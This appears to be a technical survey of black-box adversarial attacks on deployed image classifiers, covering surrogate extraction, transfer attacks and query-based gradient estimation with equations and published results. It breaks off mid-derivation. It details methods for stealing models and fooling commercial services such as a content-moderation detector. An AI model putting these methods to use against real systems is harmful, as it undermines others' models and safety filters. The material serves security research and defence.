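# Surrogate-based and direct query-based black-box attacks on deployed models

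## What the attacker can see and what queries are for

In a black-box attack, the attacker tries to make a machine-learning model err by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without being able to look inside it. Many companies sell this kind of access to their models. For example, a customer uploads a photograph and gets back a label, perhaps with a confidence score. An attacker with the same access can get hold of a similar model, find an input that misleads it, and submit that input to the deployed model. Alternatively, the attacker can send many slightly different inputs to the deployed model and use its answers to guide the changes. Most of the published research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

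The deployed model under attack is the *victim model*. An *adversarial example* is an input that the attacker has changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, then put the photograph in a different class.

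### The limit, the goal and the loss

To make "slightly" precise, researchers usually require that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the changed one and ε is the *perturbation limit*. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. If values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a twentieth of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under this norm, the attacker can stay within the limit by making a few large changes or many small ones.

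Researchers use both norms for convenience. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that norm limits match real threats poorly. For example, someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. The paper defends the limits anyway because a precise limit gives researchers something they can test.

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the victim model returns any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model returns the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong label.

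To search for an adversarial example, the attacker needs a quantity to push on. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. The loss is near zero when the model is confidently right, and it grows as the model's confidence in y drains away. When the attacker holds the whole model, one formula describes the standard attack, projected gradient descent, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present it:

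$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel changed by more than the perturbation limit back to that limit. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and steps in the opposite direction to lower the loss. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on two datasets of small images, the loss levelled off after a few steps, and 100,000 random starting points around the same picture led to similar final losses, so the attack is close to routine for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

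An attacker who sees only the model's answers can't compute the gradient directly. With the model's parameters, one backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it. The naive method nudges each pixel value up, then down, and compares the two scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that this takes 536,406 queries for a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, which has 268,203 values, and an attack needs many gradients.

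Adding random noise doesn't work well either. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise shifts the output by zero on average, because the positive and negative changes cancel. The effect therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the change, which the victim model's owner keeps hidden.

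### Feedback and access

How much an attacker can recover depends on what the victim model returns. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by their assumptions about the attacker. One axis of the taxonomy is feedback, which has three levels.

The attacker sees the most when the victim model returns a confidence score for every class. With these scores, the attacker can compute the loss at any input, but not its gradient. Ilyas and colleagues describe a not-safe-for-work image detector offered by Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. The detector had two classes, so the single probability it returned gave the attacker both scores.

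More often a service returns scores for only the k highest-ranked classes, as Google Cloud Vision did. The attacker can then compute the loss only while the relevant class is on the list. Ilyas and colleagues wanted that service to label a photograph of skiers as a dog, but "dog" did not appear in the output for the original photograph, so they had no score to increase.

The least informative victim models return only a label, such as a face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "mismatch". The attacker learns only which side of the decision boundary the input is on (the boundary is the surface in input space where the label changes). Nearly all tiny changes to an input leave the label the same, so comparing an upward change with a downward one almost always reveals nothing. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the common names *score-based* for attacks that use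 scores and *decision-based* for attacks that use only labels. Many papers call the latter "hard-label" attacks.

Access is a separate axis, which Suya and colleagues define as the ability to query the victim model before sending the final input. The main division is between attackers who have this ability and those who don't. A malware author trying to evade the scanner on a stranger's computer doesn't have it, because the author can't see the scanner's results. Attackers who can query the model usually face some limit, such as price. Clarifai's detector cost upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. Unlimited access is rarer but possible, for example when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor such as Intel's SGX. The enclave protects the model's parameters, but the attacker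 can make as many queries as the machine can process.

People use "black-box" for all of these situations, which causes some confusion. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists "no-box" as a separate category, for an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

The two remaining axes are the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data, where quality means how closely it resembles the victim model's training data. The survey also records whether the attacker can use models that others have trained. Existing attacks are unevenly spread across these categories. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed explicitly for top-k scores, although they consider this the most likely setting for attacks on commercial services.

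### Three uses of a query

The taxonomy classifies what a query returns. How the attacker uses the response matters just as much when comparing the resources attacks require, and there are three possible uses.

In *extraction*, the attacker sends inputs to the victim model, records its answers and trains a copy on them. The attacker has full access to this copy, called a *surrogate*. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker runs the gradient attack on the surrogate offline, then submits the resulting input to the victim model. The training inputs need not resemble the picture the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker only has to train the surrogate once, because it can be reused for other pictures.

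In a direct attack, the attacker instead queries the model with variants of one image, using each answer to choose the next variant. This needs no surrogate, but the attacker must start over for each new image.

The third use of queries is to check whether a finished input works. An attacker who downloads a suitable surrogate and crafts the input on it needs the victim model only for this check. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines its transfer attacks in this strict sense, with "zero queries to the target during attack generation". The check is still useful because transfer can fail. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that such methods offer no guarantee of success.

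Classifying attacks by the attacker's access can give different groups than classifying them by what the queries are for. Suya and colleagues treat "transfer attack" as a synonym for an attack without interactive access. But an attacker who extracts a surrogate queries the victim model heavily before the transfer, and the survey's table lists surrogates trained during interaction under interactive access. Classifying by the purpose of the queries treats extraction and transfer as one route and counts the queries at the stage where they occur.

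Some attacks are hard to classify. A workable test for steering is whether the *content* of the next input depends on the previous answer. Suppose an attacker prepares ten candidates on a surrogate and submits them one by one until one works. The candidates existed before the first query, so the answers only determine when the attacker stops. This is still checking, and still a transfer attack, even though Suya and colleagues would have to grant the attacker interactive access. If the attacker studies the failures and redraws candidate six accordingly, the attack becomes a hybrid.

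However, checking several candidates against the target raises the chance that at least one works. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which 18% of targeted examples transferred from a group of ready-made surrogates. If five candidates for one picture each had an independent 18% chance, at least one would work 63% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller because candidates from the same surrogates tend to fail together. Still, a transfer success rate means little unless the number of tries is also reported.

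A surrogate that the attacker retrains during the attack is harder to classify. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a related design, CGAttack, which models how adversarial changes are distributed. CGAttack keeps part of what it learned in advance and updates the rest by querying the victim model. By the test of content, the victim model's answers steer the attack, because they alter the learned model, which then alters the next input. Suya and colleagues likewise class attacks that refine a surrogate with the victim model's answers as *hybrid attacks*, which both use a surrogate and query the victim model. The timing and choice of inputs distinguish extraction from steering. Queries on unrelated pictures, sent before the attack on a given picture, train a copy, while queries on variants of that picture, sent during the attack,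 steer the attack even if the attacker's software stores them as training data.

An attacker with a ready-made surrogate can take the surrogate route without any extraction. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) built the threat model of *PubDef* around this case and tested defences against attacks from 24 public models. The attacker sends no queries before the final submission, but depends on someone having published a model that resembles the victim model closely enough. Suya and colleagues grade such an attack by the data used to train the public model, since the attacker benefits from that data without holding it. They also warn that suitable public models may not exist outside image recognition, especially in security-critical areas.

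Some attackers use neither a surrogate nor steering. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests deployed image-moderation services with simple transformations that were not optimized against those services. NIST describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimization.

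### Why success rates do not compare

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted inputs for which an attack works within its limits, so its meaning depends heavily on those limits. Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied what the attacker could see, using an attack suited to each case, and kept the goal (a randomly chosen target class) and the limit (ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞) fixed.

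| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The label-only attack succeeded nearly as often as the others, though it was tested on 100 images and the others on 1,000. It needed more than 230 times as many queries as the attack that saw all scores, which was possible because the experimenters set a very high query cap. Success rates differ more under a tight cap. Suya and colleagues report that at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost always.

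A performance gap between attacks that use different kinds of feedback also partly reflects how much work researchers have put into each kind. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to victim models that return only the top score, and an existing label-only attack mostly beat it without using the score. More information cannot hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the result reflects the state of the methods.

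The perturbation limit matters as much. In the survey's experiments, nearly all transfer attacks on ordinary classifiers approached 100% success at an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, but some fell below 60% at 8/255. Results under different norms also don't convert into each other. Changing each of the 268,203 values in a 299-by-299 picture by 0.05 respects an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 26, which would far exceed an ℓ2 limit of 5, for example. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue that an adversarial example that is small only under ℓ∞ may be worth knowing about, but does not refute a defence's promise of safety up to some ℓ2 limit.

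Many decision-based attacks start from an input that the victim model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original image, as Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) describe in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks. Because the input is misclassified from the start, the attack's success rate depends on the maximum distance from the original that the experimenter sets and on how many queries the attack is allowed.

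Goals differ in difficulty too. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one specific label. Success rates also depend on which pictures are counted, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers disagree on whether the victim model must classify the original correctly. The Inception-v3 network that Ilyas and colleagues attacked classified 78% of pictures correctly, so an untargeted attack that counted every picture would score about 22% before changing any pixels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, rules out direct comparison of success rates across threat models or objectives. Zheng and colleagues evaluate their attacks separately for each of the four combinations of goal and norm. For attacks that query the victim model, they report the average and median number of queries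 alongside the success rate.

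## Crafting the attack offline on an extracted copy

Training a surrogate image classifier normally takes tens of thousands of labelled pictures, which most attackers don't have. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got around this by starting with about a hundred pictures and having the victim model label the rest. Their attacker sees only the victim model's labels and knows little about it beyond its task, such as sorting pictures of digits into ten classes.

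### Growing a training set from a hundred pictures

The attacker has to decide which inputs to send. Sending all of them is impossible, since a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms. Random noise doesn't work either. Papernot and colleagues tried it, and the surrogates they trained on noise failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures that the victim model normally receives. They used the half-trained surrogate to choose the next queries instead:

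1. The attacker collects a small seed set, for example ten pictures of each digit, and picks a type of network that suits images.
2. The attacker queries the victim model for the label of each picture.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate from scratch on the labelled pictures.
4. Using the surrogate, the attacker makes one new picture out of each old one and adds the new pictures to the set.
5. The attacker goes back to step 2, where only the new pictures need labels.

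The fourth step is *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*. If S_ρ is the set of pictures after ρ rounds, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here Õ(x) is the label the victim model gave to x. The Jacobian J_F(x) is a table of how fast each output of the surrogate F changes with each pixel, and the square brackets pick out the row for that label. So each new picture is an old one with every pixel moved up or down by λ, which Papernot and colleagues set to 0.1. This is meant to concentrate queries in the directions where the surrogate's output varies most, because the surrogate needs more labels there to reproduce the victim model's decision boundary.

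Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 seeds into 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 pictures. Each picture needs its label only once, so the total number of queries is also 6,400. Ten rounds would take 102,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) limits this growth with *reservoir sampling*, which draws a fixed number of items from a list, giving each the same chance of being chosen. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker augments only κ randomly drawn pictures per round. This reduces the total from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ), where n is the number of seeds and ρ is the number of rounds. With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries.

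The same paper also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds. Without the reversal, the pixel values drift out of the permitted range after a few rounds, and the attacker has to clip them. When the victim model was a neural network, the reversal raised the surrogate's agreement with it on test digits from 78.01% to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.90%.

Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker crafts the adversarial example with the *fast gradient sign method*. This is projected gradient descent cut down to a single step as long as the whole perturbation limit:

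$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L_F(x, y)\right)$$

The loss L_F is the surrogate's, so this step needs no queries.

### Digits, traffic signs and two cloud services

MetaMind ran an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data and then answered queries with a label. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its architecture or parameters, so the test was black-box, but the model was in their own account and nobody depended on it.

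They ran the attack from two seed sets. The first contained 150 MNIST images that the victim model had not trained on. The second contained 100 digits they drew by hand on a laptop trackpad, in case the first set worked only because it resembled the training data. They then altered 10,000 test digits with ε = 0.3.

| Seed set | Surrogate's accuracy at first | After six rounds | Altered digits that the victim model misclassified |
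|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST digits | 24.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 18.70% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The paper's figure of 6,400 queries fits the trackpad set. Six doublings of 150 seeds make 9,600.

The second surrogate got a third of all digits wrong, yet the victim model misclassified nearly four in five of the adversarial examples crafted on it. The attack did not cause all of these errors, because the victim model already misclassified about 5% of unaltered digits. As Papernot and colleagues raised ε, the victim model put more and more of the digits into just two classes, 4 and 8, and at ε = 0.25 it classified 89% of the 3s as 8s. An attacker who needed some other wrong label would probably have succeeded less often.

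For a second test, the same researchers trained a victim model on 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Three surrogates reached accuracies between 60.12% and 71.42%. At ε = 0.3, at least 98.98% of the altered pictures fooled the surrogate they came from, and between 64.24% and 69.03% also fooled the victim model. Pictures made with the least accurate surrogate transferred at least as well as those made with the other two. Extraction was less efficient in this test. Six doublings of the seed sets of 500 and 1,000 pictures come to 32,000 and 64,000 queries, while the victim model itself had trained on 35,000 pictures.

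Papernot and colleagues then used Amazon's and Google's machine-learning services to train digit classifiers, which each reached about 92% accuracy. Starting from 100 seeds, they attacked both with two types of surrogate: a neural network and a logistic regression, a much simpler model based on a weighted sum of the pixels. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

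| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with reservoir sampling and sign reversal | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The best-known results, 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries, were obtained without reservoir sampling, by doubling a set of 100 seeds three times. The benefit of reservoir sampling shows in the middle row, where the results come close to those in the bottom row, and in one case exceed them, with less than a third of the queries. Amazon's documentation revealed that its model was also a logistic regression, which partly explains why the logistic surrogate did so well there with so few queries.

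These are old results on easy tasks. MNIST digits are small, centred and almost purely black and white, so a person can still read them after every pixel has changed by up to 30% of the brightness range. For photographs, researchers commonly limit the change to 8/255, or about 3%.

### Why a mediocre copy can be enough

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model-stealing research, distinguishes three measures of a copied model. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, fidelity is how often it agrees with the victim model, and transferability is how often adversarial examples crafted on it also fool the victim. A thief who wants to sell a rival product needs accuracy, while a transfer attack needs only transferability. Transferability depends on the direction of the loss gradient around the attacked image, which is a much narrower property than overall accuracy.

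Even a rough estimate of that slope can be enough. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the output by εmn. Suppose the attacker's surrogate gets the sign right for only a share p of the inputs, regardless of the size of their weights. The wrong moves then cancel some of the right ones, reducing the shift to εmn(2p − 1). At p = 0.5, the attacker is guessing and the shift is zero. At p = 0.6, a fifth of the full shift remains, which may be enough when the input has hundreds or thousands of values. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only a sketch of the mechanism.

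Papernot and colleagues looked for such agreement in their own models. Over a set of N digits they recorded the sign of the loss gradient at every pixel, once for the surrogate and once for a locally trained victim model. Let p be the share of digits for which the sign at a given pixel is positive in the surrogate, q the same share in the victim model, and r the share for which it is positive in both. If the two models had nothing to do with each other, r would equal pq. The test statistic adds up the departures from this over all pixels:

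$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \frac{(rN - pqN)^2}{pqN}$$

It ranged from 61,403 to 88,813 across the surrogates, compared with 596 for two random sets of signs, so the gradients are clearly related.

The size of the statistic doesn't explain much by itself, however, because the surrogate with the lowest score, which shared the victim model's architecture, transferred best. The location of the agreement is more informative. Surrogate and victim model agreed most often on pixels near the centre of the picture, where the digit is, and they agreed more as the surrogate went through more rounds. Surrogates that transferred less well also agreed on fewer pixels. Papernot and colleagues present this as an intuition and leave a formal treatment to later work.

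A surrogate can misclassify many digits and still have its decision boundary roughly where the target's is near a particular image of a 3. Suya and colleagues attribute a transfer attack's success both to how similar the two models are around the relevant boundaries and to the attack algorithm, which has to find examples that exploit more than a quirk of the surrogate.

Adversarial examples can transfer between two models even when neither is a copy of the other. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow split the MNIST training set into five separate parts and trained a network on each. Examples crafted on any one network fooled each of the others at least 49% of the time. For five logistic regressions, the rate was above 94%. Models that learn the same task from similar data apparently share many weak spots, so extraction increases a similarity that already exists.

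### When the copy is not enough

The resemblance weakens when the surrogate and victim are different kinds of model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow crafted examples on five types of model and tested each batch on all five. The neural network was the hardest to mislead, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on which type of model the examples were crafted on. Part of that spread may be due to the size of the changes, because the crafting method for decision trees altered the images far less than the other methods did.

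Sometimes the extraction itself fails. A decision tree classifies a picture by a series of yes-or-no tests, so its answers jump instead of changing smoothly, and the neural network surrogate trained with both refinements matched only 48.62% of its labels. Support vector machines, which separate classes with flat boundaries, were poor surrogates for every type of model except other support vector machines. They matched about 12% of a neural network's labels, which is little better than chance with ten classes.

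Architecture matters among neural networks too, perhaps more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. At ε = 0.4, 75.74% of the examples crafted on a surrogate with the victim model's architecture transferred, compared with 43.48% to 54.45% for three surrogates without convolutional layers, which scan a picture for small local patterns. An attacker who knows that the inputs are pictures would include such layers anyway, so the effect matters little in practice for images. The right architecture may be harder to guess for less familiar kinds of input.

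Training the victim model on adversarial examples can also defeat the attack. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way with ε = 0.3, then attacked it with examples crafted on a surrogate at the same ε. The attack examples fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time and the victim model 1.31% of the time.

### What extraction costs on photographs

Much of the later work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "ship". The task is small by current standards, but the 2016 method already performs poorly on it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, ran the method as a baseline with 150,000 queries, labels only and a limit of 8/255. Its untargeted examples fooled the victim model at most 10.76% of the time. Researchers may not get the best results from a rival's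 method, but the gap from 84% is too large for that to be the main reason.

Many newer extraction methods are *data-free*, meaning that the attacker has no real images, not even seeds. A second network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The victim model labels them, the surrogate trains on the labels, and the generator then trains to produce more useful images. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) traces how researchers have defined "useful". An early method, DFME, looked for images on which the surrogate and victim model disagree. Training the generator this way requires the victim model's gradient, which takes a great many queries to estimate. A later method, DisGUIDE, trains two surrogates and looks for images on which they disagree with each other. The attacker can measure this disagreement offline, and whenever the two surrogates disagree,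 at least one of them differs from the victim model.

The generator keeps changing, so the surrogates train on a different sort of image in every round, and their accuracy varies widely. In one DisGUIDE run on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Without real images to test on, the attacker can't tell when to stop.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, MetaDFME, reduces these swings. In each round, the attacker trains a temporary copy of the generator for two steps to produce images on which the surrogates currently disagree, and sends that copy's images to the victim model. The permanent generator then moves only part of the way towards the copy, so successive batches have more in common. In the second quarter of a ten-million-query run, the surrogates averaged 76.37% accuracy, against 61.20% for DisGUIDE.

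*CaBaGe* (2024) also reduces the number of queries, but by using several generators that produce the classes in equal numbers. When the victim model returned only labels, it matched DisGUIDE's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 6.32 million queries, 21% fewer than DisGUIDE. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it needed 6.07 million, or 39.3% fewer. When the victim model returned scores, 2.43 million queries were enough on CIFAR-100.

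So a data-free attacker still needs millions of queries. Shi and colleagues report needing far fewer, because they used queries only to adjust a surrogate they had already trained on artificial pictures. They generated 200,000 of these pictures with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, using prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, so they already knew the labels. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of Nguyen and colleagues. The victim models were between 93% and 96% accurate.

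| Method | What the attacker sees | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Scores | 30 million | 59.09% |
| DisGUIDE | Labels | 10 million | 81.82% |
| MetaDFME | Labels | about 2 million | about 75% |
| MetaDFME | Labels | 10 million | 85.24% |
| Diffusion pictures | Nothing | 0 | 80.6% |
| Diffusion pictures | Labels | 5,000 | 81.51% |
| Diffusion pictures | Scores | 5,000 | 88.8% |
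| Diffusion pictures, no advance training | Labels | 5,000 | 47.9% |

The 5,000 queries added about eight percentage points to the surrogate's accuracy when the target returned scores, but only about one when it returned labels alone. In the label-only case, nearly all of the accuracy came from Stable Diffusion, which had learned what cats and ships look like from a vast stock of real pictures. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* points out that attacks of this kind are presented as data-free but rely on outside data through the generator. This doesn't matter to an attacker, since anyone can use Stable Diffusion. But it means that the number of queries fell from millions to thousands mostly because the attacker starts with a pretrained generator. That should help much less where public image generators have learned little about the subject, as with industrial scans.

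High accuracy was also not enough for the attack. Shi and colleagues raised the budget from 5,000 to 150,000 queries for their transfer attacks because they considered transfer harder than copying. Untargeted examples made with several small gradient steps, within a limit of 8/255, fooled the CIFAR-10 victim model 70.79% of the time when the surrogate had trained on labels and 98.68% when it had trained on scores. The targeted rates were 70.72% and 88.71%. It's odd that the targeted attack did as well as the untargeted one with labels, since any successful targeted example also succeeds as an untargeted one. The untargeted attack may have been weaker than it could have been.

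These experiments also complicate the finding that a mediocre copy is good enough. As the budget rose from 10,000 to 200,000 queries, the surrogate's accuracy rose by less than four points, from 84.22% to 87.8%, while the attack's success rate rose from 68.79% to 99.32%. Shi and colleagues conclude that accuracy and transfer rise together. But during the advance training on artificial pictures, before any queries, the attack's success peaked within about five passes and then declined, even as accuracy kept improving. Both results make sense if the surrogate learns the victim model's particular boundary from that model's answers, but not from further training on generic pictures. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor measure of how well the surrogate has learned that boundary.

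It is hard to say how far the resources needed for a successful transfer attack have fallen overall. Nguyen and colleagues measure only accuracy. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* finds perturbation limits ranging from 0.01 to 0.9 among twelve papers that report transfer rates, and concludes that the scores can't be used to rank the extraction methods. It adds that the query budgets in such papers are upper limits the experimenters chose, and an attack may have reached its final quality with far fewer queries.

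### A guarantee for a single picture

Unlike all of these methods, the attack in *Contract And Conquer* has a proof of success. It builds a new surrogate for each picture and retrains it on the victim model's outputs for failed attempts. Strictly speaking, this makes it a hybrid attack, but the proof is about the quality of the surrogate.

The attacker starts with a picture x and a perturbation limit ε, draws 10,000 pictures from a public collection, keeps the 299 closest to x, and has the victim model label those and x. The attacker then trains a small surrogate network on these 300 pictures until, for each one, the victim's label scores more than 2η above every other label, for some fixed η. Next, the attacker runs a gradient attack on the surrogate within the limit ε and submits the result, z₁, to the victim. If z₁ doesn't fool the victim, the attacker adds it to the training set with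 the victim's label, retrains the surrogate, and looks for z₂ in a smaller region around z₁. Each step between successive candidates can be at most t times as long as the one before, where t is slightly below 1.

After enough rounds the candidates lie very close together, and the proof turns on this. The distance between z_j and the candidate before it is at most t^(j−1)·ε. Let γ be the most that any of the surrogate's scores can change per unit of distance. Once γ times the distance is below η, moving from one candidate to the next can't overturn a lead of 2η, so the surrogate must give both the same label. That label is wrong, because z_j fools the surrogate. But the surrogate has trained to give the earlier candidate exactly the label that the victim model gave it. So the victim model had already misclassified the earlier candidate, and the attack had succeeded. This must happen by round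 n, where

$$n - 1 \ge \frac{\ln(\gamma\varepsilon/\eta)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker can fool the surrogate in every round. If the victim model classifies everything within the limit correctly, no adversarial example exists, and the assumption eventually fails because the surrogate has trained on so many correctly labelled neighbours of x that the gradient attack can no longer fool it. That failure doesn't prove that the victim model is robust. Each new search region surrounds the last failed candidate, so the search may have excluded a real adversarial example elsewhere within the limit several rounds earlier. *Contract And Conquer* defends the assumption as checkable in practice and lists weakening it as future work.

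The number of rounds is another difficulty. The experiments used t = 0.99. If γε/η were 10, the formula would allow about 230 rounds, each with a full retraining of the surrogate. The ImageNet experiments capped the attack at 500 queries per picture and used the first 300 for labels. Even at one query per round, the guarantee would apply within the remaining 200 only if γε/η were below about 7.4, and the attack actually tried ten candidates per round. The paper doesn't report γ or η, so it's unclear whether the guarantee covered any of the runs.

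The method still worked well as a practical attack. With access only to labels, it succeeded on all 100 ImageNet photographs against the classifier ResNet-50, using 488 queries on average. Its average ℓ∞ change was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for the closest direct attack in the comparison. But the stated limit was 0.125, so some of the counted successes exceeded it, possibly because the attack starts its candidates from randomly shifted versions of the photograph. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.061, well inside the limit.

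## Querying the victim directly when it returns scores

An attacker who can see the victim model's scores can estimate the gradient by comparing the loss at nearby images, then run gradient descent on the victim model itself, without needing a copy. The naive method needs half a million queries for a single gradient, so the difficulty is doing this with fewer queries.

### One pixel value at a time

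Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the slope separately for each pixel value. The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. For pixel value i, the attacker queries the victim model twice and computes

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is a picture that is zero everywhere except for a 1 at value i, and h is 0.0001. The loss f uses the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained classifier often gives almost all of the probability to one class, and without the logarithm that class's score would obscure changes in the others.

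To save queries, the attacker changes only 128 pixel values per iteration, using 256 queries to measure their slopes instead of computing a full gradient. For photographs, the attacker also searches for a coarse change of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size, which reduces the number of values to adjust from 268,203 to 3,072. If that fails, the attacker moves to finer grids and concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far.

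The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs. Chen and colleagues report iterations rather than queries, but their limit of 1,500 iterations equals 384,000 queries per photograph. They tried the targeted attack on a single photograph of a bagel, which they wanted Inception-v3 to label "grand piano". The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

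On smaller images, Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with transfer from an extracted surrogate. ZOO's targeted success rates were 98.9% on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, while the best transfer rates were 26.74% and 11.48%. They attributed the gap to the losses that occur when an example moves between models, which ZOO avoids. That is probably right, but ZOO was also allowed far more queries. The MNIST surrogate started from 150 digits and, after five rounds of augmentation, needed about 4,800 labels from the victim in total. ZOO could use 768,000 queries in one run on one digit, with up to nine runs per digit. The transfer baseline also looks weak. Its best untargeted rate on MNIST was 40.6%, less than half of what Papernot and colleagues had reported for the same kind of extraction.

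### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues stopped measuring individual pixel values and measured slopes along random directions, each of which changes the whole picture. Their method is a form of *natural evolution strategies* (NES). The attacker draws n pictures of random noise, u₁ to u_n, in which every value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each one, the attacker queries the victim model with a little of the noise added and again with the same amount subtracted:

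$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x - \sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

F is the score of the class the attacker wants, and σ, which was 0.001 in the experiments, sets the amount of noise. If adding u_i gives a higher score than subtracting it, u_i has a positive weight in the sum. Otherwise, its weight is negative. The estimate is right on average. For small σ, the bracket divided by 2σ is the slope of F along u_i, or u_i·∇F. The average of (u·∇F)u over random noise u is ∇F, because the values in u are independent and have variance 1.

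The attacker then takes an ordinary projected gradient step, using only the signs of the estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries (25 pairs) per estimate, so the median of 11,550 queries for their targeted attack on Inception-v3 corresponds to 231 steps.

### Why the number of pixels drives the cost

Fifty queries reveal very little about a gradient with hundreds of thousands of entries. To see how little, suppose that the loss is linear near the picture, with gradient g. The attacker measures the slope along q random directions v₁ to v_q, which all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. This gives q numbers, v_i·g. They contain no information about any part of g that is perpendicular to all q directions, so the attacker's natural estimate is the part that they do reveal:

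$$\hat{g} = \sum_{i=1}^{q}(v_i \cdot g)\,v_i$$

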